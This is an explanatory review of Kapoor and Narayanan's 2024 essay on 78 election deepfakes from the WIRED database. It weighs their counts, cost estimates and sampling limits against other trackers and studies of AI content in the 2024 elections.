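# Kapoor and Narayanan's 2024 Study of 78 Election Deepfakes

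## What did Kapoor and Narayanan set out to test?

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem* is an essay by Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan on how people used artificial intelligence in the 2024 elections. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, published it in December 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan went through all 78 entries in a database kept by the magazine WIRED. They concluded that half of the entries involved no attempt to deceive anyone, and that the deceptive ones would have cost a few hundred dollars at most to make without AI. They argued that asking why people want misinformation will do more to reduce it than trying to limit how much of it others can produce.

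A deepfake is an image, audio clip or video that someone has made or altered with AI so that it shows something that did not happen. A cheap fake misleads without AI, through cut or slowed-down real footage, hired actors or a false caption on an old picture. Kapoor and Narayanan use "misinformation" only for outright false information, not for slanted framing of true facts. Many of the sources also use "disinformation", which means false information that someone spreads on purpose. The study's "cases" are WIRED's entries, and despite the study's title, some are not deepfakes. They include chatbots that gave voters wrong answers and candidates who openly used AI to translate a speech.

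### The fear of an "AI election"

The study opens with a claim from the World Economic Forum, which in January 2024 ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk facing the world over the next two years. The Forum's *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024) linked the ranking to AI, which it described as amplifying distorted information, and to upcoming elections in which almost three billion people were due to vote.

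The ranking measured expectations. According to the World Economic Forum's press release *Global Risks 2024* (2024), it drew on a September 2023 survey of over 1,400 risk experts, policy-makers and industry leaders, taken before nearly all of the elections in question. Respondents rated false information in general, and "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" was a separate item that ranked 29th over the two-year horizon. The Forum connected the top-ranked risk to AI in its commentary, and the commentary was what spread.

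Many others held the same view. Sanders (2024), in *The apocalypse that wasn't*, recalled 2024 as the year of "the first AI elections", with 3.7 billion eligible voters in 72 countries. He cited a Pew survey from that autumn in which Americans who expected AI to be used mostly for bad in the election outnumbered those who expected it to be used mostly for good by nearly eight to one. A later review of the evidence, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*, collected the predictions, including one of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". It also reported a large survey of AI researchers in which 86 percent had serious concerns about AI helping falsehoods to spread, so people who knew the technology well were worried too.

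### Earlier alarms

Kapoor and Narayanan see all this as the latest round of an old pattern. Their oldest example comes from the age of photo retouching. On 29 July 1912, Senator Henry Cabot Lodge introduced a bill to criminalize creating or distributing a "fraudulent or untrue photograph" without the approval of the person it showed. PetaPixel's *113 Years Ago, the US Tried to Outlaw Fake Photographs* (2025) gives the penalties as up to six months in jail or a fine of up to $1,000. The bill died in the Senate.

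Their next example is GPT-2, a language model (a system trained to continue text) that OpenAI announced in February 2019 without releasing the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news articles and faked social media posts among the possible malicious uses. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, and its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the 2020 US election, the release of Meta's LLaMA model in 2023 and the arrival of AI photo editing on smartphones in 2024. They argue that each time, people predicted a wave of fakes that did not come.

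This history is decent evidence that people over-predict harm, but rather poor evidence about any particular new tool. OpenAI qualified its 2019 finding by saying it thought misuse would become more likely once text generators produced more reliable and coherent output, which they now do. The 1912 episode is also less of a false alarm than it looks. Pessimists Archive's *The 1912 War on Fake Photos* traces the demand for a law to a fugitive, wanted for people trafficking, who had a fake photograph of himself with President Taft and had reportedly used it to win his victims' trust. The harm was real, but it was fraud against individuals, and the study excludes fraud.

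### What the authors had predicted in 2023

The two authors were not neutral observers of this argument. They had made a forecast, and the study was their check on it.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a large language model available only to approved researchers. About a week later someone leaked it. According to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023), anyone could then download and alter the model. (The 2024 study says Meta released LLaMA openly, although it was the leak that made the model public.) Many experts expected an explosion of scams and propaganda. In March Narayanan and Kapoor replied with *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, whose subtitle states their thesis that the bottleneck is not the cost of producing disinformation, "which is already very low".

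Kapoor and Narayanan began by noting that models only slightly weaker than LLaMA, such as GPT-J, had been available for years, yet they could find no documented case of malicious use apart from one research study. They thought it unlikely that such misuse had gone unnoticed, because less sinister misuse had surfaced quickly: students had handed in machine-written homework, a science fiction magazine had been overwhelmed by machine-written submissions, and the news site CNET had published machine-written investment advice full of errors. Their explanation, which they credited to Seth Lazar, was that writing lies had never been the limiting factor in influence operations, the organised and often state-run efforts to shape opinion by covert or misleading means. If so, automating the writing would do little to help these operations.

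They also said that people should lower their estimate of the risk if there were still no reports of malicious use in the months after the leak, and that it would be evidence against releasing models openly if criminals began using malware written with language models in real attacks.

The weakness of this test is that malicious use might be hard to detect, as a colleague, Matt Salganik, immediately pointed out. He compared the problem to counting wildlife, where biologists correct their counts because some species are harder to spot than others. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that this was possible in theory but implausible, since software for recognising AI-generated text works fairly well in the aggregate, even if it errs on single items. Three months later they warned that such software was inaccurate, and that OpenAI's own version missed about three-quarters of AI-generated text. Both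 statements can be true, because a poor detector may still reveal a large volume of such text if someone runs it over a whole platform. But someone has to do that and publish the result, and the March essay ended by asking social media companies to do so. If companies haven't looked for malicious use, the lack of reports from them is only weak evidence that it isn't happening.

In the June 2023 essay *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that getting a false story into people's feeds is far harder than making it, and that generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or video) does nothing to ease this distribution bottleneck. Their example was a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market. The picture was crude, with fence bars that blurred into each other. It spread because the account that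 posted it had a blue check mark, which made it look like a news organisation, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers passed it on. Kapoor and Narayanan thought an old photograph of a bombing might have spread just as well.

This forecast was about the effect of deepfakes, not their number. In the June essay, Kapoor and Narayanan expected "many more" of them in the 2024 campaign, and wrote that if they reached voters, one major reason would be that platforms had rolled back their protections against misinformation. In their own summary of the essay, *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, they wrote that AI reduces bad actors' costs but gives them no new capabilities.

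There was one exception, in the reading list at the end of the March essay. Two papers recommended there had stressed that a personalised conversation can persuade far better than a single message sent to everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, and called this ability "probably the biggest threat from LLMs" (large language models) for both disinformation and fraud. Such persuasion is much harder to count than fake videos or cloned voices, since a private exchange between a voter and a chatbot leaves no clip for a fact-checker to find. A survey of known election fakes can therefore test Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about cheap content, but it can hardly test the threat they had named as the larger one.

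### Why the question matters for open-weight models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or "weights", anyone can download and run on their own machines. LLaMA effectively became one after the leak. The developer of such a model cannot see how people use it or take it back. US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley raised this point in a June 2023 letter to Meta, arguing that a company can update a centralised model when abuse appears, but a released one "will always be available to bad actors".

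The dispute depends on how much harm releasing a model's weights adds. If making false content was already cheap, a free and unmonitored tool for making it adds little, and one of the common arguments for keeping weights secret is weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor drew this inference in March 2023, though they declined to say whether companies should release their models. A year later, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, including Narayanan, developed it into a general method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked about marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond what closed models or older technologies already make possible. They judged six of seven earlier analyses of misuse incomplete by this standard, including the one on disinformation. But they found that open models added considerable risk in the case of sexual images of people who had not consented.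 The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) later described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right measure.

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, reported to the President on open model weights. *Societal Risks and Well-Being*, a chapter of that report, cites the June 2023 essay for the view that production cost is not the bottleneck. It also cites researchers who expected AI to make propaganda campaigns better and larger, and calls the assessments mixed. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA recommended that the government not restrict the wide availability of model weights.

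When Kapoor and Narayanan asked at the end of 2024 what each deceptive fake would have cost to make without AI, they were running a marginal-risk test, with Photoshop and voice actors as the baseline. They ran only half of that test, because the study does not sort its cases by whether the tool was open or closed. Even a favourable answer on election misinformation would leave most of the senators' letter unanswered, since the letter was mainly about fraud, malware, harassment and sexual deepfakes.

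### What the study leaves out

Kapoor and Narayanan say explicitly that AI fakes do real damage elsewhere, but they set aside nonconsensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material. They also set aside financial scams, because a more convincing video may well help a scam and because the remedies differ. This excludes four cases in the database in which fraudsters had used deepfake videos of politicians. Finally, they set aside the liar's dividend, the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as an AI fake.

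Most of this follows from their earlier writing. The June 2023 essay had named sexual deepfakes and voice-cloning scams as areas where AI does make things worse, since neither needs a large audience to do harm. Omitting the liar's dividend is harder to justify, because a politician who dismisses a real recording as fake is spreading a falsehood about politics, and AI makes the excuse believable. Sexual deepfakes also have a political side, as NTIA noted, because people can use them to discredit women in public life. The title's claim about political misinformation therefore covers less than readers might assume.

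### The WIRED database

Kapoor and Narayanan took their evidence from the WIRED AI Elections Project. WIRED launched the project on 30 May 2024 with *How AI is Impacting Elections Around the World* (Elliott, 2024), promising to follow AI in and around campaigns in more than 60 countries for the rest of the year. Vittoria Elliott, the reporter who introduced the project, explained in *2024 is the year of generative AI elections* (2024) that it was started because most coverage dealt with one fake at a time and nobody could see the breadth of what was happening. She did not assume that the findings would be bad, and mentioned satire and personalised campaign outreach as potentially beneficial uses.

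WIRED set out its rules in *AI Election Project Methodology and Submission Information*. Entries had to come from "in the wild", which excluded laboratory demonstrations. Text, sound, images and video qualified, whether AI had made them entirely or altered something real. WIRED's staff looked for entries themselves and took submissions from readers and researchers. They included an item only if they or another outlet were highly certain that it involved generative AI. That certainty could come from the maker's admission, an expert's analysis of the file, or the context, such as a dead politician appearing to endorse a living one.

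Some of the other rules make the collection broader than "election deepfakes of 2024" suggests. It includes cases from 2023, because several countries voted early in 2024 or had campaigns already under way. It also includes scams that use a politician's face, on the reasoning that these can hurt a candidate even when the message isn't political, and fakes of celebrities endorsing a party or candidate. An item that crossed borders counts once for each country it affected.

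The standard of proof had the opposite effect, because it excluded fakes that nobody could confidently attribute to AI, which may include some of the best-made ones. WIRED acknowledged that its rules could favour video over text and audio, which are harder to identify, and places where it had readers and sources. It called the list "almost certainly an undercount".

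## What did the 78 cases contain, and how representative were they?

Kapoor and Narayanan sorted WIRED's 78 entries by whether the person who used AI intended to make viewers believe outright false information. A fake recording of a candidate saying something they never said counts as deceptive, but a parody or a speech that a candidate openly translates with AI does not. A chatbot's wrong answer to a voter also counts as non-deceptive, because nobody set out to mislead the voter. Because only intent counts, a satirical video stays non-deceptive even if thousands of people take it for real.

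### The counts

Of the 78 cases, 39 were deceptive and 39 were not. Four of the deceptive cases were financial scams, which the study sets aside. Without them, 39 of 74 cases, or 53 percent, were not deceptive. The essay's introduction originally stated that most AI use was not deceptive, which is true only if the scams are excluded, and then by 39 cases to 35. The version on the Knight First Amendment Institute's site now carries a correction that withdraws that wording and gives the fractions as 39 of 78 with the scams and 39 of 74 without them.

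Kapoor and Narayanan also published the spreadsheet behind these numbers, *WIRED data*. Each row gives a case's country, its purpose and the verdict on intent. Adding up the rows by purpose gives this breakdown:

| Purpose | Deceptive | Not deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning | 3 | 20 |
| Sowing discord or confusion | 18 | 1 |
| Voting misinformation | 11 | 0 |
| Trolling or defamation | 1 | 6 |
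| Overreliance (mostly chatbot errors) | 0 | 5 |
| Scams | 4 | 0 |
| Hateful rhetoric | 0 | 3 |
| Propaganda | 2 | 1 |
| Education, privacy, government messaging | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 39 | 39 |

Campaigning is the largest group, with 22 cases in the essay, 19 of them apparently meant to improve campaign materials. The spreadsheet has 23 and 20. The non-deceptive uses include a real-time translation tool for the Indian prime minister and speeches that an Indonesian consulting firm wrote for candidates with AI. The three deceptive uses are Donald Trump's pictures of Taylor Swift fans supporting him, fake pictures of Trump with Black voters, and images of Joe Biden in military fatigues.

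Kapoor and Narayanan thought that some deepfakes had improved the information available to voters. Venezuelan journalists used AI avatars to present news that the government disliked, to protect real presenters from reprisals. In the US, the Arizona Agenda, a local news organisation, made deepfakes to teach its readers how easy it is to manipulate video (the spreadsheet lists one of the Senate candidate Kari Lake). A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed his remarks at meet-and-greets, and a clone of his voice read them aloud to voters, who knew it was a clone.

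Other non-deceptive cases are much less appealing. Three, all classified as hateful rhetoric, involve far-right parties in France, Italy and Germany. Another is deepfake pornography of the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Kapoor and Narayanan set such images aside, yet still count this case among the 39. They concede that non-deceptive content can be harmful, but their example is chatbots that get election questions wrong.

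The title refers to deepfakes, but at least 11 of the 78 cases seem, from their descriptions, to involve only text or chatbots. They include four cases of wrong answers from products such as Grok and Copilot, as well as campaign chatbots and machine-written text. Eight of the 11 are non-deceptive. Without the 11, 31 of the remaining 67 cases (46 percent) are non-deceptive, and excluding scams as well raises the figure to 49 percent. The finding that half the cases were non-deceptive therefore roughly holds for deepfakes alone.

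### One verdict per case

Intent is hard to judge from a video, and Kapoor and Narayanan made these judgements themselves. Their essay doesn't mention a second person sorting the cases independently, which is the usual way to check whether different people applying the same rule reach the same answer. The spreadsheet lists a single verdict for each case, without reasons.

Some of the classifications are debatable. Kapoor and Narayanan count a deepfake of the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi being sworn in as prime minister as non-deceptive campaigning. Perhaps it was obviously a supporter's fantasy, but a viewer could also have taken it for news. They classify a fake news website aimed at the US elections as overreliance, the same category as the chatbots. The website, the Ocasio-Cortez case and a video of a Pakistani politician belly dancing all have entries for what a non-AI version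 would have cost, although the essay describes such estimates only for the deceptive cases. Kapoor and Narayanan may have changed their minds about these three, or they may have filled in estimates that weren't needed.

The split is so even that a few verdicts could decide which group is the majority. If a second reader moved three cases from non-deceptive to deceptive, 42 of the 78, or 54 percent, would be deceptive. The broad finding would still hold, since a large share of the cases would involve no deception. But this method cannot support a claim of "most" or "exactly half."

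Researchers who have sorted similar material found it difficult. Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*, introduced a database of political deepfakes at Purdue University. They let coders record several goals for one item, such as satire and reputational harm, and acknowledged that identifying goals "involves subjectivity and inference". Nemani and Garimella, in *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*, had at least three trained local annotators judge each WhatsApp post in a set from the 2024 Indian election, on questions such as whether it was misleading or hateful. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, most categories scored between 0.3 and 0.5. Sorting parodies from forgeries may be easier, but nobody has shown this.

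The verdicts also depend on whose intent counts. One of the posts behind Trump's Swift images carried a "satire" label. Its maker was apparently joking, but Trump used the pictures to imply real support, and the study's verdict is based on his intent. The same picture could have been classified either way, depending on who posted it last. Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters (2026), in *The good, the bad, and the obscure*, avoided some of this problem by sorting cases from two trackers into seven practices: informing, campaigning, dissenting, disinforming, defaming, impostering and spoofing. They used these practices to discuss whether the communicator was authentic and whether the content was correct. This approach handles the Californian's cloned voice better than a yes-or-no verdict, because the voice was artificial but the message was his own.

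### Fakes that nobody noticed

The database's most important weakness is that it includes only items that somebody noticed and established were made by AI. Suppose, hypothetically, that another 39 deceptive fakes circulated in 2024 and nobody recognised them. The real total would be 117, and the non-deceptive share would fall from 50 to 33 percent, even if every case in the database were classified correctly.

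A reader who said they contributed to WIRED made this objection in a comment on the essay. They called the database fun but useless for academic purposes, and complained that Kapoor and Narayanan had drawn a definitive conclusion from a tiny subsample of known AI content. They said people make AI content every day that nobody knows is AI. They also mentioned AI images purporting to show disaster relief collapsing, which Republican politicians had begged their constituents to stop sharing. None of the 78 rows describes those images, so the database also missed AI content that people had noticed.

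Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in a footnote that the low total could mean either that deepfakes were a smaller problem than people had feared or that the database had many gaps. They supported the first reading by noting that other trackers had similar totals, such as the 133 entries collected by the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank.

This is a weak reply, because the second list misses much the same kinds of deepfakes as the first. According to the methodology page for the German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images*, the tracker includes a deepfake only if the media covered it or fact-checkers analyzed it. It relies mainly on English-language media, leaves out text, and counts several deepfakes with the same story as one entry. Two lists compiled largely from news coverage will tend to be similar in length regardless of how many deepfakes went unreported.

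The essay compares only the lengths of the two lists, but their overlap would help estimate the total number of fakes. Biologists estimate an animal population by marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If lists of 78 and 133 fakes had 70 in common, the same method would put the total near 150. With only 20 in common, it would be over 500. Even the higher estimate would probably be too low, since a fake that makes headlines is likely to appear on both lists and a fake in a private chat on neither.

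The German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings* gives some reason to worry about private chats. Many of its 133 deepfakes, from 30 countries, first spread through WhatsApp groups rather than public posts. Audio, which WIRED's rules may undercount, featured in 69 percent of the deepfakes. But the Fund also found that artistic campaign promotion was as much a feature of AI use as the intent to deceive, which fits Kapoor and Narayanan's even split.

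The spreadsheet lists each of the three cross-border cases once, under "Multiple", so WIRED's practice of counting such cases once per country had little effect on the total. The sample does skew towards the US, which accounts for 24 of the 78 rows, probably because American deepfakes are more likely to be reported and not because nearly a third of all election deepfakes are American.

### Why the trackers disagree

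Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, written for the Brookings Institution, explained how hard it is to collect a more representative set of cases. Their team at New York University wanted to record ordinary uses of AI, especially in state and local races, so it asked consultants, through the American Association of Political Consultants, to send material they had made with AI. Very few did, perhaps because voters dislike AI in campaigns. Research assistants then went through the political ads in Meta's and Google's public archives one at a time, looking for a small grey "digitally created" label. They could not search for the label because the archives left it out of the data that researchers could download.

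Brennen and colleagues ended up with 71 examples. The Purdue database, which also includes posts by ordinary users, had just under 500, but those went back to 2017. Brennen and colleagues saw no widespread use of AI to deceive voters in their examples, and agreed that the worst predictions had failed. But they called it "impetuous" to conclude, in the words of the study's title, that political misinformation is not an AI problem. They argued that there was too little data to draw a firm conclusion either way. That seems right about how much AI content there was and how it affected voters, but it does less to weaken the narrower claim that many of the known cases were harmless.

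The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland, used media reports to compile a larger set of cases from all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) reports 215 incidents, 69 percent of them described as having a harmful role. In its press release, IPIE wrote that these incidents were "portrayed as having a harmful role", so the percentage reflects how the media covered AI as much as how AI was used.

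Harm is also a wider category than deception. The study's 39 deceptive cases, plus the non-deceptive ones filed under trolling, hateful rhetoric and overreliance, make up 53 of the 78, or 68 percent. That is close to IPIE's figure, but the match may be a coincidence, since the two teams used different cases and different rules. Even so, "half were not deceptive" and "two-thirds were harmful" can both be fair descriptions of the same sort of collection.

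### Measuring AI content directly

Another approach is to test a large body of posts for AI, whether or not anyone has complained about them. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, did this with posts about the US presidential election from July to September 2024. They used GPT-4o to classify about 2.5 million images as AI-generated or not, and got a usable answer for nine in ten. GPT-4o classified 12 percent of those as AI-generated, more than a quarter of a million images. A separate detector classified the text of 1.4 percent of posts as AI-written.

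Compared with the 24 American rows in the spreadsheet, these numbers show that a count of entries is a poor measure of the volume of content. An entry can cover a single robocall or, like the row on AI clips on TikTok before the British election, many videos. "Half of the cases" therefore means something like half of the news stories, not half of the images or half of what voters looked at. Chen and colleagues did not sort their images by intent, so their work does not provide the equivalent share for images.

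In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) collected campaigns' own websites, emails and X posts for 12,977 candidates for US office between 2023 and 2025. Their AI detectors flagged 7.6 percent of about 30,000 texts and 6.1 percent of about 105,000 images. They checked 505 X posts with flagged images by hand and found no AI disclosure from the candidate or the platform in any of them. A tracker that relies on campaigns to disclose their AI use will miss nearly all of this content.

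The text figure is more reliable, because independent evaluations have found few false alarms from that detector. The image figure is doubtful. In a trial on 340 images, half of them AI-made, the image detector wrongly flagged 5.2 percent of the whole set, or about one in ten of the images that were not AI-made. If it did as badly on campaign photographs, false alarms alone could account for everything it flagged. Gueorguieva and colleagues did not measure deception either, but campaign websites and emails are mostly routine material that trackers ignore. That suggests routine uses of AI go unrecorded far more often than deceptive ones, which is the opposite of the bias in the invented example.

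The best evidence on this point comes from India. Chauchard and Garimella (2026), in *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections*, studied WhatsApp, where outsiders normally cannot see what people share. According to Fabio Giglietto's summary of the paper, 3,547 people in nine districts of Uttar Pradesh donated data from their WhatsApp groups. A tool removed identifying details and blurred faces before the data left their phones. The donations yielded 2.1 million images from March to July 2024, including the general election period. Chauchard and Garimella ran a random tenth of the images through one AI model as a first filter and a second as a check. People then reviewed the 3,158 flagged images.

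They confirmed that 0.7 percent of the images were AI-made. After correcting for those the first filter had probably missed, they estimated the share at about 1.1 percent, with a range of 0.9 to 1.8. Two-thirds of the AI images were greetings, devotional pictures and similar images, and nearly a quarter were art or entertainment. Only 3.7 percent were explicitly political, which implies about fifty such images in the whole sample, and misinformation was rare. AI images were less likely than others to carry WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" label.

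This is a much better sample than any tracker's, because nobody had to find an image suspicious for it to be included. Its limits mostly concern which fakes it could detect. It covers only images, and only in one state, whereas most of the deepfakes on the German Marshall Fund's list used audio or video. The first filter caught 98 percent of test images from one older generator but only 49 percent from FLUX.1, a more photorealistic one, so the most convincing fakes were the most likely to be missed. Blurring faces protects the donors, but it may also hide what makes a political deepfake recognisable. The people who agreed to donate may also have belonged to tamer groups than those who refused.

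The 1.1 percent is also hard to compare with the 12 percent on X. Chen and colleagues selected posts about the election and relied on a single model's output, while Chauchard and Garimella included every kind of picture people send each other and had humans confirm the result.

An earlier draft by one of the same researchers shows how much the choice of sample matters. In *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, Garimella looked only at viral content, some 2,000 items from WhatsApp groups in rural India. He again found very little AI content, but this time deceptive material and propaganda were prominent in it, along with political memes, erotic videos and inspirational messages. WIRED's database is closer to this kind of sample, because journalists and fact-checkers mostly notice what spreads or causes trouble. Half is therefore probably too low an estimate of the harmless share of all AI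 content in the 2024 elections. But that share is a poor guide to how much deception voters met, because a million extra AI greeting cards would raise it to nearly 100 percent without reducing the number of fakes.

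## Could the deceptive fakes have been made as cheaply without AI?

For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, by hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they put it at a few hundred dollars at most in every case.

In the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan give only an upper limit of a few hundred dollars, without the rates or quotes behind it. That limit is believable for a single picture or a short voice recording, but it is harder to apply to entries that cover many videos, such as the British TikTok clips, because a few hundred dollars per clip would add up.

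### The Swift pictures and the Biden robocall

Kapoor and Narayanan examine two widely discussed examples. In the first, Donald Trump shared pictures implying that Taylor Swift had endorsed him and that crowds of her fans were attending his rallies in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts. Many news outlets blamed AI. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that anyone could have added an endorsement to an existing photograph of Swift, and that the campaign could have produced the crowd pictures by handing out free T-shirts at a rally or looking for Swift fans already there. Two of the images were real photographs of a Trump supporter who likes Swift, and Kapoor and Narayanan could not tell whether the picture of Swift was made with AI or ordinary editing software.

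The cheap T-shirt alternative is not quite equivalent, though. If a campaign photographs real Swift fans who support Trump, the photographs are genuine and mislead only by suggesting a mass movement. They might have worked just as well politically, but they would not have been misinformation as Kapoor and Narayanan define it.

In the second example, a robocall used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to ask people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The man who made the clone said it took him about 20 minutes and cost about $1. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone calls, fined the person behind the call $6 million. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the call played the same recording to everyone, so a voice impersonator could have read the message about as easily. They add that the FCC enforces its robocall rules whether or not a caller uses AI. They also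 doubt that the call had much effect, because listeners would have had to believe that the president was personally phoning to ask them not to vote.

Saving a few hundred dollars on the voice hardly matters when the possible fine is that large. But besides being paid, an impersonator has to agree to the job, and may later talk about it. A forger who uses AI can avoid that risk, although this one did not, since somebody else made the clone.

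Kapoor and Narayanan found that one video listed as AI-generated in WIRED's database actually featured a hired stage actor. This mistake is perhaps better evidence for the cost claim than either example, because a performance without AI passed for a deepfake even under WIRED's standard of proof. It is also a reason to distrust the sorting of fakes into AI and non-AI, since people who make this mistake can presumably also fail to recognize AI-generated videos.

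### How common cheap fakes were

Fakes made without AI were common in 2024, as we would expect if they were cheap and good enough. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the News Literacy Project, a US education group, whose collection of known election misinformation contained seven times as many uses of cheap fakes as of AI-generated content. One Indian fact-checker reviewed roughly ten times as many cheap fakes and conventionally edited items as deepfakes. In Bangladesh the ratio was over twenty to one.

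Some of these fakes took very little work. Somebody slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words. Somebody else cut the word "not" from a video of the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi saying that Narendra Modi would not win.

The ratios are stronger evidence than the price estimates because they reflect what people chose to do rather than what they could have done. They depend on fact-checkers recognising AI fakes, but even if the News Literacy Project had missed half of the AI fakes, cheap fakes would still have outnumbered them by more than three to one. A more serious limitation is that the ratios reflect the tools of 2024. They also count every item equally, regardless of how many people saw it.

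### From one fake to a thousand

Kapoor and Narayanan are probably right that hardly anyone needed AI to make one of these fakes. That doesn't show that AI made little difference overall, because the cost of making one fake is a poor guide to what happens when somebody wants a great many.

Suppose, for illustration, that a fake recording costs $200 with a voice actor and $1 with AI. A campaign that wants one recording saves $199, which is too little to matter. If it wants 1,000 versions, each naming a different town and a different local grievance, it pays $200,000 for actors or $1,000 for AI. A government or a national campaign could afford the actors, but a handful of activists could afford only the AI.

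The example overstates AI's cost advantage in two ways. An actor who has recorded the first version would charge much less to change the name of the town in the next. The $1 figure also leaves out the maker's time. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 recordings would take 333 hours, or about eight working weeks. With both corrections, the cost gap could become quite small. It widens again only when software produces the versions without anyone working on each one, which language models made easy for text before it was easy for sound or video.

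Operations used to need many people to produce this kind of volume. Russia's Internet Research Agency, which tried to influence the 2016 US election, had a staff of 400 at its height and published almost 1,000 items a week across 470 pages, accounts and groups, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is two or three items per person per week, although the staff also had to maintain fake personas.

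### What AI changed in Taiwan and India

For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues asked people who make political content and people who try to counter manipulation what AI had been useful for. They held 55 interviews with 72 people, 35 in Taiwan and 37 in India, around the two countries' 2024 elections. In Taiwan they interviewed fact-checkers, journalists, researchers and officials. In India they also interviewed influencers, political consultants and advertisers.

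They agree with Kapoor and Narayanan that people could often achieve realism with cheap-fake methods before AI. They say AI brought three other improvements by making posts harder to recognise as part of a campaign, turning material in one medium into another, and letting people work in languages they did not know.

An Indian influencer explained that if everyone hired to promote a hashtag posts the same caption, fact-checkers notice and call it sponsored. ChatGPT supplied more varied captions than a hired writer would. The operators still paid people to post them, because that labour was cheap. Daepp and colleagues also cite an experiment by Dash and colleagues, in which people were more likely to take AI-varied posts for a real consensus than identical copied ones. In Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer,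 described people in the US using the same trick, repeatedly altering a post slightly until some versions get past moderation.

An Indian consultant showed the interviewers how he prompted AI tools to make videos of content that would once have been text or a still picture. Taiwanese fact-checkers saw content farms, which build online audiences to sell or to earn advertising money, move from text to video in the same way. Fact-checkers find video harder to trace because most video platforms have no tool for finding where a clip first appeared.

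Taiwan uses traditional Chinese characters, while mainland China uses simplified ones. Mistakes in converting between the two had long helped people in Taiwan spot influence operations, and AI makes such mistakes easier to avoid.

Comparing costs one item at a time doesn't show how AI could help a whole operation. A Taiwanese writer could produce one fluent post for very little money, so using AI for that post would save almost nothing. But an operation run from abroad would need many such writers, and would have to trust them.

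The interviews are good evidence of how and why people used AI, but not of how often they used it or whether it worked. Daepp and colleagues got their information about attackers in Taiwan from the people who oppose them, and some of it is inference. For example, Ethan Tu, the founder of Taiwan AI Labs, suspected one group of accounts partly because they argued too fluently in more than one language to be ordinary Taiwanese users.

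Daepp and colleagues also think Kapoor and Narayanan misunderstand why deceptive deepfakes were scarce. They group the pair with researchers who point to limits of quality, cost and distribution, whereas the Indian creators talked about legal trouble and damage to their reputations. The two sides disagree less about cost than this suggests, since Kapoor and Narayanan also deny that cost was the obstacle. And if creators held back for fear of prosecution, a cheaper tool would not have changed their minds. That fear does little to restrain people who post anonymously or from another country, and they benefit most from varied posts and fluent translation.

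### A propaganda site before and after AI

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda* (an unrelated paper, despite the title), measured how one real operation changed when it began using AI. DC Weekly, a website belonging to a Russian influence operation, posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Until September 2023, it copied articles word for word from other outlets, mostly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced their names with its own. On 20 September, its articles began to use original wording. One article published that day included a stray notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it, and later articles contained pieces of the operators' instructions.

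Wack and colleagues collected the site's 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times what it had been. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so they used the busier period before that as the baseline, which makes the estimate more cautious. They could not rule out that something else at the site, such as staffing, had changed at the same time.

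After the switch, the average article also covered a wider mix of topics, with its score on a statistical measure of topic diversity rising from 0.29 to 0.45. Because this measures the mix within each article, it is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole became more varied. The site's sources changed too, and it drew on Fox News and on Russian state media, whose articles the AI translated into English. The operators also had AI score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to rewrite.

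To test whether quality had suffered, Wack and colleagues showed American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after. In the 880 responses they analysed, both sets made readers agree more with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

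AI did not make the propaganda more convincing, which fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. The result for output is a problem for their method. Copying an article costs almost nothing, so by their test AI would have saved DC Weekly almost nothing per article, yet the site published far more once it had AI. Wack and colleagues do not know what the operation spent. A plausible explanation is that copying had limited the site to the few outlets that already had the right slant, while AI could add that slant to an article from any outlet. One leaked note described an article as favouring Republicans and Trump while showing Democrats and Biden in a negative light.

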